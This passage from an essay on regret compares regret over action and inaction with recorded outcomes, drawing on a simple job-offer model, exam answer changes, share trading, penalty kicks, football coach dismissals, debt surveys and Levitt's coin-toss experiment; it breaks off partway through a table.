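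Regret and low well-being may also share a cause. If the other job would have made Peter happier, turning it down could explain both his dissatisfaction and his regret, even if neither affects the other. That would support the outcome account, but the correlation would look the same if he were unhappy for an unrelated reason and blamed it on declining the job.

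## How real outcomes could produce the same pattern: caution, numbers and missing feedback

The stories about shareholders and coaches give acting and not acting the same bad result. J. Feldman, Miyamoto and Loftus (1999), in *Are actions regretted more than inactions?*, argue that the results differ in real life because people screen their actions for foreseeable harm. Before deciding whether to resign, Helen asks what could go wrong, and she stays if the answer worries her enough. This screening removes the worst ideas before people act on them.

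Any test that stops bad ideas will also stop some good ones, and a stricter test will stop more of them. If people are too strict, they will make few mistakes by acting and many by not acting. They could then regret inaction more than action, even if they felt, justified and remembered both kinds of mistake in the same way.

### A model of job offers

A small model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose Peter receives many job offers. Each would raise or lower his well-being by some amount, which we can call the true gain. The true gains follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half the offers would make him better off. Peter sees only a signal, which is the true gain plus a random error that follows the same bell curve. He accepts an offer if the signal is above some threshold.

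At first the threshold is 0, so Peter accepts any offer that looks better than his present job. The gain and the error are each as likely to be positive as negative, which gives four equally likely cases. When they have the same sign, he decides correctly. When they have opposite signs, he decides wrongly if the error is larger in size than the gain, which happens half the time. One offer in eight is therefore a bad one that he accepts, and one in eight is a good one that he declines. He accepts 50 offers in 100, so 25% of his acceptances and 25% of his refusals are mistakes.

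He could not do better with any other threshold. Half of the variation in the signals comes from real differences between offers and half from errors, so the true gain is on average half the signal. An offer that looks 0.2 better than his job is worth taking because it is 0.1 better on average, while one that looks 0.2 worse is 0.1 worse on average.

Now suppose Peter is cautious and accepts only offers with a signal above 1.

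| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted, out of 100 | 50 | 24 |
| Mistaken acceptances, out of 100 offers | 12.5 (25% of acceptances) | 3 (12% of acceptances) |
| Mistaken refusals, out of 100 offers | 12.5 (25% of refusals) | 29 (38% of refusals) |
| Average loss from a mistaken acceptance | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Average gain missed by a mistaken refusal | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Average true gain of an offer exactly at the threshold | 0 | 0.5 |

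The cautious Peter rarely accepts a bad job, because an offer has to look very good before he takes it. But he turns down 29 good offers in every 100, about ten for each bad one he accepts. His missed gains are also larger than his losses. He accepts a bad offer only if the error exceeds the loss by more than 1 point, which seldom happens when the loss is big, whereas he can turn down a fairly good offer with no error at all. In this model, missed gains are therefore both more common and larger than losses, which are the two claims of the outcome account.

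Caution changes the mix of Peter's mistakes much more than their number. He makes 32 mistakes per 100 offers instead of 25, but the share that are refusals rises from half to nine in ten. He also gains about a fifth less from his offers overall.

The surveys found a much smaller majority of regrets about inaction. If every mistake led to one regret, a threshold of only 0.12 would produce the 57% share found in Pink's survey. An offer at that threshold would be worth just 0.06 on average. So even if the outcome account is entirely right, the people surveyed may have been only slightly too cautious.

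The sizes of the mistakes fit the surveys less well. If regret depended only on the size of the loss, a cautious population should regret inactions more intensely, but the surveys found them equally intense or slightly less so. Either people are not very cautious, or something other than the loss increases regret over actions or reduces regret over inactions.

Regret may also depend only loosely on the size of a loss. Bonnefon and Zhang cite an earlier story experiment in which larger financial losses led to more expected regret when the same people judged several losses, but not always when each person judged only one. People usually consider their own regrets one at a time, without a similar loss of a different size for comparison.

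Some evidence suggests that inactions have wider consequences than actions, at least in people's own accounts. *Regret as Autobiographical Memory* (Davison, 2010) describes a study by Rajagopal, Raju and Unnava in which regretted inactions had more consequences than regretted actions and affected more areas of life. But someone who often thinks about a missed chance has more time to imagine what it would have changed.

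### Average and marginal choices

Comparing people who acted with people who didn't is a poor test of the outcome account. The model shows why: even if those who changed jobs are happier than those who stayed, it doesn't follow that more people should have changed jobs.

With a threshold of 0, the offers Peter accepts make him 0.56 points better off on average. If a thousand people started out equally happy and used this rule, those who moved would end up better off than those who stayed by the same average amount. This gap would arise because the movers had better offers, even though nobody was too cautious.

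The gap would remain even if people were reckless. With a threshold of −1, they would accept 76 offers in 100, including many that looked worse than what they had. The movers would still gain 0.29 on average, because they would have turned down the offers that looked worst.

With the cautious threshold of 1, the movers gain 0.92 points. This doesn't show that the others missed out, because the offers they declined would have left them 0.29 points worse off on average. Even in this cautious group, most refusals were right. Advice to accept slightly more offers would help, but advice to accept all of them would do harm.

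Only marginal choices, where a person is nearly undecided, show whether people should be more or less cautious. If Peter lowers his threshold slightly, his decision changes only for offers just below it, so whether the change helps him depends on those offers alone. On average, they are worth 0 at the best threshold, 0.5 at the cautious one and −0.5 at the reckless one.

The value of marginal choices is hard to measure because people who are equally undecided may still differ in ways that affect their outcomes. One solution is to decide for them at random, for example by tossing a coin.

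Marginal choices also don't describe everyone's regrets. If the marginal offers turned out to be worth 0.5, that would show people are too cautious, but a particular refusal could still have been right. The people who most regret refusing may not have been close to accepting.

### Why chosen options disappoint

When people take their estimates at face value and act on the option with the highest one, the result is on average worse than they expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when estimates are too high no more often than they are too low, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated.

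*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the same overvaluation when someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, even if they aren't picking the best of several. The cautious Peter chooses this way. On average, the offers he accepts look 1.83 points better than his job but turn out to be only 0.92 points better.

The opposite happens with the offers he declines. On average they look 0.58 points worse than his job, but they would have been only 0.29 worse. If he later finds out what they were like, many will seem better than he expected. He may conclude that he was too timid, even though his refusals were right on average.

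The cautious Peter usually gets less than he hoped for, but 88% of the jobs he accepts still leave him better off than his old job would have. His disappointment alone is therefore not a reason to regret moving.

With a threshold of 0, the curse also leaves the two kinds of mistake equally common. Accepted offers turn out 0.56 points worse than they looked, and declined ones would have turned out 0.56 points better. But the two surprises may come at different times. Helen finds out within weeks that her new office is noisy, while Peter may not hear for years that the firm he turned down was a decent place to work.

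Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. In the model, this means halving every signal. On average, a person who does this is neither disappointed by the options they take nor surprised by the ones they decline. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A company that drills hundreds of wells could compare its estimates with the results, but someone who changes jobs three times has few results to compare.

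### What people never find out

People learn how their actions turn out but seldom learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. This could make them too cautious, and keep them that way, even if they don't fear change.

Suppose 100 people each try a freelance project. On average, freelance work suits them exactly as well as their regular jobs, but any single project may by chance go better or worse. They take on a second project only if the first goes well, and then judge freelancing by the average of their experiences so far. About half have a bad first project and never try again, so they never discover that they were unlucky. Of the other half, a quarter have a second project bad enough to change their minds. About 62 of the 100 end up wrongly believing that freelancing is worse than a regular job.

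Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People who repeat what has gone well will be biased against options that at first seem worse than they really are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options, so people can seem to dislike risk and change when they have only learned from a one-sided sample. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who still choose an option that looks bad, but less often.

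Reducing the bias has a drawback. Denrell and March show that people who learn more slowly from results, or remember them less reliably, are more willing to try risky and new things, but are also more likely to stick with options that really are bad.

Disappointment can make people more cautious too. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2022) describes an entrepreneur who decides which projects to launch. In the paper's example, scaled up here for readability, each project costs 40 and brings in between 0 and 100. Suppose the entrepreneur's estimate of the revenue is exactly right half the time and a random number otherwise.

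The best rule is to launch every project whose estimated revenue is at least 30. An estimate of 30 is correct half the time. The other half, it is unrelated to the actual revenue, which then averages 50. The expected revenue is therefore 40, which just covers the cost.

An entrepreneur who takes the estimates at face value will use a cutoff of 40 instead. The projects she launches have an average estimate of 70 but bring in only 60. She concludes that her estimates are 10 too high and raises the cutoff to 50. The projects that pass the new cutoff fall short by even more, 12.5 on average, so she raises it again and ends up at about 53. Of every 100 projects she considers, she then rejects 23 that would have been worth launching on average. She never sees how the rejected projects would have done, so she can't tell from her records that the cutoff is too high.

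The example shows that people who try to learn from disappointment can become too cautious, but it doesn't show that many of them do. Antler and Bachi point to oil extraction, where audits typically find smaller reserves than the estimates that led companies to choose a site. This is good evidence that companies are disappointed, but it doesn't show that they go on to reject good sites, and it is even weaker evidence that people treat careers or marriages the same way.

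Missing feedback can also make people too ready to act. Antler and Bachi compare their result with a model by Philippe Jehiel in which entrepreneurs look at projects that others have launched, form their own impression of each and note how much it earned. Those projects had already impressed somebody else, so they do better than an average project that makes the same impression. The entrepreneurs overlook this and set too low a cutoff for launching projects of their own.

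If Peter judges by his own past job changes, he may notice that they fell short of his hopes and become too wary. But if he asks friends who changed jobs how it went, he will hear mostly from people who had good reasons to switch, and he may become too eager.

Missing feedback is also a problem for the outcome account. It leads people to decline many good options, but it also keeps them from learning that those options were good, so they have no particular reason to regret declining them. The people who gave up freelancing after one bad project, for example, think they were right to do so.

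Some consequences of inaction may come to light later, when a friend does well at the firm Peter turned down or the house he decided not to buy doubles in price. Bonnefon and Zhang suggest that the consequences of inaction become clear only over time. If so, this delay would produce the temporal pattern even if people never felt differently about mistakes of action and inaction.

The cautious Peter would need to recognise only a small share of his mistaken refusals for his regrets to match the French survey, where 48% of recent regrets and 56% of older ones were about inaction. Suppose he recognises his 3 mistaken acceptances at once and regrets every mistake he recognises equally. He would then match those figures if he recognised about 9% of his mistaken refusals in the first year and 13% in the long run.

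The two percentages were picked to fit the survey, and other percentages would fit almost any result, so this match is easy to get. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know when people learned about the options they had declined. If late news is the cause, regret over a refusal should grow after good news about the option and shrink after bad news. If regret grows just as much when no news arrives, imagination is the more likely cause.

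### More refusals, more regrets

People aren't necessarily too cautious just because a large majority of their mistakes are refusals. Suppose Peter's typical offer would make him 1 point worse off, so that only 16 offers in 100 are good. He should now trust a high signal less, since it is more likely to come from an error, and the best threshold rises from 0 to 1.

With that threshold, he accepts 8 offers in 100, and 3 of the 8 are mistakes. He declines the other 92, and 11 of those refusals are mistakes. Accepting is a mistake about three times as often as declining (34% against 12%), yet four in five of his mistakes are refusals because he declines far more offers than he accepts, like the person who declined 100 chances and took 20.

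The threshold of 1 is too cautious when half the offers are good, but exactly right when most are bad. Someone who sees only that Peter turns down most offers and misses many opportunities can't tell which situation he is in. The marginal offers would distinguish the two, since they are worth 0.5 in the first case and nothing in the second.

Asking people for their greatest regret of each kind still favours whichever kind they have more of. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for values that follow a bell curve. The largest of two values is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of three 0.85 and the largest of ten 1.54. So if someone has ten inaction regrets and two action regrets of the same typical strength, the worst inaction regret will be stronger by about one standard deviation on average.

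If people had seven regrets about inaction for every three about action, this question would produce the 70% majority that Gilovich and Medvec found, even if both kinds of regret were equally strong.

The two large later studies that had people compare one regret of each kind found nearly even splits over a lifetime. If those people had more inaction regrets to choose from and picked the strongest of each kind, their action regrets must have been more intense on average. With ten inaction regrets and two action regrets, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation. But people may just name a regret that comes to mind instead of searching their whole lives for the strongest. The number of regrets would then matter less, and an even split would suggest that the two kinds are about equally strong.

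### What the model leaves out

Peter considers each offer and then decides, but the accumulated failures that Gilovich and Medvec noted often involve no single decision. In two studies of middle-aged and older people, Davison separated regrets about specific events from general ones, such as not having worked harder at school. General regrets were more often about inaction than action, while specific regrets were equally likely to be about either.

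This is evidence against the simplest version of the outcome account. If people regretted inaction more because they turned down too many good offers, the same pattern should appear among specific regrets, since a refused offer would normally be one.

The model could still apply to small choices that people make repeatedly. A student who decides every evening whether to study or go out may set the threshold for studying a little too high each time. No single evening matters much, but after four years the student may regret not having worked harder. The losses would be real, but they would come from a habit rather than one bad decision, so an experiment that nudges people only once might miss most of them.

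People also don't always screen their actions. Davison cites George Loewenstein's work on visceral factors, such as hunger, sexual desire, addiction and physical pain, which can drive people to do things they would reject on calm reflection. Someone who insults a friend in a rage hasn't compared a signal with a threshold. Such actions should go wrong more often than deliberate ones, which weakens the argument that people's actions are safer than their inactions.

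In the model, every result is final. In practice, people can often repair a bad action, which reduces the total loss from it and strengthens the outcome account. But they can often repair a refusal too, by accepting the next offer. If good offers keep coming, Peter loses only the time until the next one when he turns one down, and he may be right to wait for an offer that looks much better than his present job.

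It also counts only Peter's own gains. A father who regrets working too much may have been better off for it, while his children were worse off. A measure of his own happiness would then show no mistake.

Clear mistakes don't always lead to regret. Even with the best possible threshold, a quarter of Peter's choices are wrong, and people make many choices in a lifetime. Yet 126 of the 677 people who returned the survey by Towers and colleagues said they had no regrets. Some may have been lucky or reluctant to answer, but it is hard to believe that so many had never made a choice that turned out worse than the alternative. The others must either not have recognised their mistakes or have stopped minding them.

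People may also be too cautious about some decisions, such as whether to take a course, and too rash about others, such as whether to trade shares, so a single threshold for every kind of decision is probably too simple. This would fit the Cornell interviews, where regrets about education mostly concerned inaction and the few about money mostly concerned action.

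## Regret compared with recorded results: exams, share trading, sport and debt

Some decisions leave a record of what the rejected option would have brought. An answer key shows whether a student's first answer was right, and a share still has a price after an investor sells it. With such records we can see which option did better on average, then check whether people regret choosing the worse one more.

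### Changing answers in exams

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that about three in four students think that changing their first answers in a multiple-choice exam will lower their score. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of academic staff also thought that changing an answer would probably lower a score, and 16% thought it would raise it.

Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller tested the belief that students should stick with their first answer in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005). They found 3,291 changed answers in the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The students therefore gained about 1,680 correct answers and lost about 820, a net gain of roughly half a question per student. The paper also cites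 a review of 33 studies of answer changing, none of which found that it made students do worse.

But students chose which answers to change. Someone who rereads a question and notices the word "not" has a good reason to switch. The counts show that students were usually right to make the changes they made, but not that they should have made more.

A later exam study has the same limitation. In PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, one of the researchers explains that students marked each answer as a guess or as known, and noted whether they had revised it. Most revisions led to a correct answer. On the questions students were least sure about, sticking with the first answer was wrong more than half the time. That doesn't necessarily make switching better. If a question has four options and the first answer has a 40% chance of being right, the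 other three average 20% each.

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller came closer to isolating marginal choices in an experiment with hard questions from American admissions tests. When participants were unsure, they could give two answers and say which had been their first instinct. They were wrong more often when they stuck with their first instinct than when they switched. Participants were torn between two answers in every case, though they may still have switched mainly when the second answer looked better.

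To measure regret, the researchers asked undergraduates to imagine a very important exam. The students thought it much more regrettable, foolish and avoidable to change a right answer to a wrong one than to stick with a wrong answer after considering the right one. Both mistakes lose the same mark. The shareholder story gave a similar result, but nobody knew whether switching shares was usually a good idea. Switching exam answers usually was, so exams are the clearest case of regret conflicting with results.

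Participants' memories were wrong in the same direction. After the test with two answers, they remembered that sticking had worked fairly well and switching fairly badly, although the opposite was true. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth*, a teaching page about this belief, links such memories to a general tendency to remember failures. That tendency could explain why students remember bad switches better than good ones, but not why they remember bad switches better than bad decisions to stick, which are also failures.

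In a further experiment, participants watched a contestant in a mock version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* who either always stuck with a first instinct or always switched. The researchers made sure that both strategies produced the same number of right and wrong answers. Participants were more frustrated by the switching contestant's mistakes, remembered switching as the more harmful strategy and rated it lower. Those who were more frustrated remembered the strategy as worse.

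Because the results were equal, the difference must come from how people experienced them. This supports one part of the experience account. But as with the Monty Hall game, better memory for mistaken actions makes the temporal pattern harder to explain, unless that advantage fades.

### Buying and selling shares

Wirtz and colleagues suggest that investors, too, would do better if they were more willing to second-guess their first instincts. Records of real trades give little support to this advice, at least when second-guessing means replacing shares they already own.

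In *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999), Odean examined trades made between 1987 and 1993 in 10,000 customer accounts at an American discount broker. He compared the returns on shares in the year after investors bought them with the returns on other shares in the year after investors sold them. This is close to Mr George's choice in the shareholder story, because the later return on the share he sold shows what he would have earned by keeping it.

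| Trades | Return on shares bought | Return on shares sold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trades | 5.7% | 9.0% | −3.3 points |
| Trades most likely to aim at profit | 5.5% | 11.3% | −5.8 points |
| The 10% of investors who traded most | 7.1% | 9.8% | −2.7 points |
| The other 90% | 3.7% | 8.0% | −4.3 points |

The second row leaves out most trades that people made to raise cash, reduce their tax or move to a safer share. The gap grew when Odean removed these trades, so such motives don't explain it.

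The returns also leave out the cost of trading. Commissions and the difference between buying and selling prices took about 5.9% of the average switch. With the lower return, this left the investor roughly 9 points worse off after a year, or about $900 on a $10,000 switch. The 5.9% average counts small and large trades equally, although large trades paid much lower commissions. Commissions have also fallen a lot since then, which would reduce the loss but not the 3.3-point gap in returns.

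Odean had expected to find overconfidence, but overconfidence alone can't explain these results. If investors had thought useless information was valuable, their new shares would have done about as well as their old ones, and they would have lost only the cost of trading. To pick shares that did worse, they must have had information of some value and misread it.

In the model of job offers, the people who moved gained on average, but we could infer little from that about the offers they had nearly accepted. We can infer more from an average loss, because people presumably make the trades that look best to them. If even those lose money, the trades they nearly made are unlikely to have been much better.

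*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) compared the share returns of 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year, while those that traded most earned 11.4% and the market returned 17.9%. At these rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $24,900 for the average household, $19,100 for the heaviest traders and $26,900 for the market.

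When the heaviest traders in Odean's earlier sample switched shares, the ones they bought trailed the ones they sold by no more than other investors' did, and perhaps by slightly less. This may be because they held shares so briefly that the periods after buying and selling overlapped. Frequent trading seems to have hurt returns mainly because each trade cost money.

Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, question whether heavy traders were making a mistake. They modelled rational households that have to pay to adjust their investments. In the model, as in the data, households that traded more had lower net returns, and adding irrational beliefs did not improve the fit. The difference between heavy and light traders is therefore weak evidence of irrationality. The gap in returns between shares bought and shares sold is harder to explain this way,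 because it was widest for trades that seemed to have no purpose except profit. All of these trading records are about thirty years old or more, and Bonaparte and colleagues explain the old pattern without adding evidence about today's investors.

So when people expect Mr George to feel more regret than Mr Paul, they expect more regret over the choice that did worse in practice. This doesn't justify the extra regret in the story, where the two losses are equal. But an investor who avoided switching for fear of regret would usually have been better off.

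Brokers' records don't measure regret, but *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts* (Feeney, McNair and Andelic, 2025) cites research in which people were unwilling to buy back a share that had risen since they sold it. Those who felt more regret about the rise were more reluctant. Their regret was based on a real missed gain. But the earlier sale price has no bearing on whether the share is a good purchase now, and their regret may have led them to miss further gains.

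### Goalkeepers facing penalties

A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, too fast for the goalkeeper to see where the ball is going before he decides what to do. He has to jump to one side or stay in the centre at about the moment the kicker shoots. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, collected 286 penalties from top leagues and championships.

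| Goalkeeper | Penalties | Saves | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Jumped right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |
| Stayed in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |

Goalkeepers saved penalties at more than twice the rate when they stayed put as when they jumped, yet they stayed put only 6% of the time. Bar-Eli and colleagues think goalkeepers jump to avoid regret. Because jumping is the norm, a goalkeeper who jumps the wrong way can feel he did his best, while one who stands still and concedes seems to have done nothing.

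In a survey of 32 of Israel's top professional goalkeepers, 25 considered jumping for a penalty more normal than staying in place. When asked how bad they would feel about conceding, 15 gave the highest possible rating whether they had jumped or stayed, and two gave a lower rating that was also the same either way. Of the other 15, 11 expected to feel worse after staying and 4 after jumping. This looks like the inaction effect among experts judging a decision they often face, but the difference could be due to chance.

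The goalkeepers' regret contradicts the results, as the students' did, if staying works better. The 33% save rate for staying rests on only 18 penalties, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 56%. The goalkeepers who stayed were also lucky or well informed, because 10 of the 18 shots came down the middle, compared with 29% of all shots. They saved 6 of those 10. A goalkeeper who stayed with no idea where the ball was going, and saved central shots at the same rate, would stop about 17% of penalties. The same calculation gives 12% for jumping left and 11% for jumping right, so most of the apparent advantage of staying disappears.

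Critics also object that kickers choose where to aim. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) argues that Bar-Eli and colleagues treated shot directions as fixed, like the odds in a lottery. If goalkeepers stayed more often, kickers would aim at the middle less often, and the advantage of staying would shrink until staying, jumping left and jumping right worked equally well. Bar-Eli and colleagues accept that kickers would adapt, and claim only that staying was best given how kickers behaved at the time.

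*Should I stay or should I go?* adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and data from two other studies, and concludes that goalkeepers come very close to the best possible strategy. On this view, the norm of jumping is a useful rule of thumb. Staying, when goalkeepers choose it, would then work as well as jumping, and any extra regret over staying would have no basis in the results.

The critics have the stronger case because they treat the penalty as a contest between kicker and goalkeeper and have far more data. But goalkeepers could be close to the best strategy and still stay in the centre slightly too rarely. Testing this would require data on many more central shots at goalkeepers who stayed there.

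### Replacing a football coach

People expect a coach whose team has already lost to regret leaving the team unchanged more than changing it. Football clubs often replace the coach when results are poor, which provides a partial test of whether change helps.

Teams tend to improve after sacking their coach, but we should expect this even if the new coach makes no difference. Suppose a team normally earns 1.4 points a match, but bad luck reduces this to 0.8 over five matches. The club sacks the coach, the bad luck ends and the team earns 1.4 points again. The new coach gets the credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this return to the average "regression to the mean".

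To allow for this, van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, studied seven seasons of the top Dutch league, in which clubs replaced 31 coaches before the season ended. The study measured how disappointing a team's results were by how far its points fell short of what bookmakers' odds implied. For each dismissal, van Ours looked for another season in which the same club had been equally disappointing but had kept its coach. Results improved by a similar amount whether or not the club replaced its coach. An earlier study of 14 seasons by van Ours and van Tuijl, *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams*, had reached the same conclusion.

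A modest benefit would be easy to miss with only 31 dismissals. In *Special ones?*, Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues (2024) studied 1,327 dismissals in the top two divisions of France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They compared clubs that dismissed their coach with clubs that didn't, giving more weight to comparison clubs with similar recent results, expectations and coaches. They found little if any benefit from a dismissal over the next 20 matches.

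Bryson and colleagues did find some signs of a longer-term benefit when the club made no further change during those 20 matches. But clubs keep coaches who win, so this comparison partly selects appointments that happened to work. Bryson and colleagues also describe an exception in Denmark, where Madum found that teams improved after a dismissal, but only in home matches. The same study found that clubs that had kept their coach would not have gained by sacking him, so Danish clubs may have known when a change would help. In Italy, the Netherlands and England, dismissals seemed to help until researchers compared the clubs with similar ones that had made no change.

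Boards may also act at the wrong moments. Van Ours found that clubs were more likely to replace a coach after earning few points in the last three matches, but the quality of the chances their teams had created and allowed in those matches made no reliable difference. Luck affects points more than it affects the quality of chances, so a club that reacts to points will sometimes dismiss a coach whose team is playing well and whose results could be expected to recover anyway.

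Even so, a dismissal that doesn't improve average results can be sensible. Van Ours illustrates this with a model in which a coach's ability lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the club earns nothing if that ability is below some minimum. If the minimum is 0.6 and the present coach's ability is 0.55, a new coach will be slightly worse on average, at 0.5, but has a 40% chance of reaching 0.6, while the present coach has none. A club facing relegation may therefore be right to gamble on a new coach. Average points would show neither this benefit nor the cost of paying off the old coach.

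The evidence suggests that acting after bad results is usually no better than waiting. If so, people who expect the passive coach to feel more regret are not responding to a real advantage of change. The comparison is imperfect because the coach in the story was choosing whether to field new players, while the clubs were choosing whether to replace the coach. New players might help even if replacing the coach doesn't. These studies also didn't ask club owners what they regretted.

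### People with problem debts

In the settings so far, researchers had results but little evidence of how the people who made the decisions felt. In late 2012, Feeney and colleagues surveyed 260 people who were living with a bad result, all clients of a UK company that helps people resolve debts they can't repay. Nearly all were in a legal arrangement under which they paid their creditors a fixed amount each month, usually for five years, and then owed nothing more.

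The clients described 601 regrets about the period before their difficulties. On average, only 37% of a client's regrets concerned spending or other financial decisions. Some clients blamed job loss, illness or divorce more than their own choices. But even among those who mostly blamed their spending and financial decisions, the average was 42%, and 36% of these clients mentioned no such regret.

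Feeney and colleagues suggest that regret over short-sighted spending may cool with time, as "hot" emotions often do. Such cooling would fit the experience account, because the decisions were still costing these clients money. But the clients answered only once, so the survey can't show whether their regret had faded or had never been strong. They could also name only three regrets, so someone with many could easily leave out the spending.

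Regrets about actions outnumbered regrets about inactions, unlike in most surveys of life regrets. The table shows the 495 regrets that the researchers could classify as one or the other.

| Subject of the regret | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in seeking debt advice | 7 | 92 |
| Everything else | 298 | 98 |

Feeney and colleagues think that serious debt offers few consolations and makes past decisions hard to justify, so regret over actions has less chance to fade. Another, simpler explanation is that people usually get into debt by doing things, such as borrowing and buying, so people asked about debt will mention more actions.

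We can't tell from either explanation whether borrowing was a mistake on average. Everyone in the survey had debts they couldn't manage. People who took out similar loans and repaid them without trouble never became clients, so we can't compare how often borrowing went wrong with how often not borrowing did.

The regrets over delay are easier to compare with results. Clients had waited 14.6 months on average between realising they had a serious problem and seeking advice, and 35% named the delay as a regret. Those who had waited longer tended to owe more, which suggests they were right to regret it. But they also reported better well-being.

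Both links are weak. The correlation between waiting time and distress was −0.19, so variation in waiting time accounts for less than 4% of the variation in distress. The correlation with debt was 0.15. More importantly, neither correlation establishes what effect waiting had. Feeney and colleagues suggest that resilient people may feel able to tackle their debts alone, and so wait longer before asking for help. Their resilience would then explain both the delay and their better well-being, and they might have felt even better if they had sought help sooner. The link with debt is equally uncertain, because debts may grow while people wait, but people with larger debts may also find it harder to ask for help.

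The setting may also have encouraged regret over delay, because the company funded the research and invited its own clients to take part. Clients who felt that its advice had helped them would wish they had asked for it earlier. People who had sorted out their debts without advice were unlikely to be in the survey.

Clients who regretted delaying were no more distressed than the rest. Those who regretted events outside their control, such as losing a job through ill health, were more distressed, averaging 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 36, compared with 12.7 for everyone else. This is also a correlation, but it shows that the regrets of the most distressed people need not involve an option they could have chosen.

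### When regret and results agree

Neither acting nor holding back did better in all of these settings, and regret matched the results in only some of them.

| Decision | What did better on average | Which mistake people regret more |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an exam answer | Changing | Changing |
| Switching shares | Keeping | Switching |
| Jumping for a penalty | Little or no difference | Staying, probably |
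| Changing something after a defeat | Little or no difference for coaches | Doing nothing |
| Seeking debt advice | Unclear | Waiting |

In the first four cases, what people consider normal predicts their regret better than the results do. Students are told to stick with their first answer, readers of the shareholder story seem to consider it normal to keep one's shares, goalkeepers normally jump, and a losing team is supposed to change something. In each case, people expect more regret after departing from the norm. Regret therefore matches the results when the norm is good advice, as it was for the broker's customers, and runs counter to them when the norm is bad advice, as it is for exams.

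## Life decisions settled by a coin toss

Students who change an answer and investors who sell a share usually have a reason, so their results reflect the reason as well as the change. In *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020), the economist Steven Levitt separated the effect of a change from the reason for it in much bigger decisions, by studying thousands of people who tossed a coin because they couldn't decide whether to change something in their lives.

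The website he built for this opened in January 2013 and collected data for about a year. Visitors chose a question from a menu, such as "Should I quit my job?", or wrote their own. They rated their happiness and said how likely they were to make the change. About 30% also named a friend or relative who could report on them later. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they should make the change within two months (heads) or leave things as they were for at least two months (tails). Everyone promised to obey the result, according to *This well-known economist asked people to flip a coin* (Guo, 2016).

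The site produced 22,511 usable tosses. Levitt divided its preset decisions into more and less important ones, using ratings from people who had not taken part. The important decisions included leaving a job (2,186 tosses), ending a relationship (1,686), returning to education (1,203), starting a business, moving, having a child and proposing marriage. The less important ones included splurging, dieting, breaking a bad habit, getting a tattoo and dyeing one's hair. His main analysis leaves out questions people wrote themselves and choices between two new options, such as two colleges, so the results compare making a change with keeping the status quo. Nearly all the changes also required people to do something, so the experiment can't separate the two meanings of "action".

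Participants and their friends received surveys after two and six months. Both rated the participant's happiness, but only participants said whether they had made the right decision. The published article sometimes describes the happiness scale as having seven points, which can't be right because the average answer was about 7. An earlier version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), gives the scale as 1 to 10.

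Many people followed the result of the coin toss. After two months, half of those who got heads had made the change, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. The toss had less influence on important decisions, where heads raised the rate of change by 11 percentage points.

### How the estimate works

Six months after tossing a coin over an important decision, people who had made a change were about one point happier than people who had not. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing from people's reasons for changing. Levitt's experiment used an encouragement design, which randomly nudges people towards one option and uses the nudge to estimate the effect of taking it. Chance decided who got heads, so the heads and tails groups should have been alike before the toss.

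Suppose 1,000 people get heads and 1,000 get tails. At six months, Levitt's figures imply that the heads group is happier by 0.24 points on average, or 240 points in total. It also contains 112 more people who have made a change. The coin made no difference to what the other 888 did. If it affected happiness only through people's decisions, the whole 240 points must come from the 112 whose decision it swayed, which makes 2.15 points each:

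estimated gain = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails) = 0.24 ÷ 0.112 = 2.15

The standard error is 0.65, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.4 points. The six-month survey about an important decision was answered by 2,874 people, but the estimate applies to the roughly 320 whose choice depended on the coin. We can't tell who they were, because someone who got heads and resigned might have resigned anyway.

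Those 320 people saw their options as almost evenly balanced, so if they had been weighing them well, those who changed and those who stayed should have been equally happy on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide.

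This is the most direct support for the outcome account so far. Peter would be right to regret staying if he was as undecided as these people and would have gained as much from leaving.

### Happiness and decision satisfaction

Two months after the toss, participants also said whether they had made the correct decision and whether, knowing how things turned out, they would make the same choice again. These answers measure decision satisfaction, which is how a person judges their choice, as distinct from how their life is going. At six months, participants said whether they were better or worse off than at the time of the toss.

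The table shows estimates of how making a change affected people whose decision the coin swayed, with standard errors in brackets. Happiness is on the ten-point scale. The other answers are scored 0 (wrong, different or worse), 0.5 (in between) or 1 (correct, same or better).

| Outcome | All decisions | Important | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, two months | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.55 (0.50) | −0.07 (0.12) |
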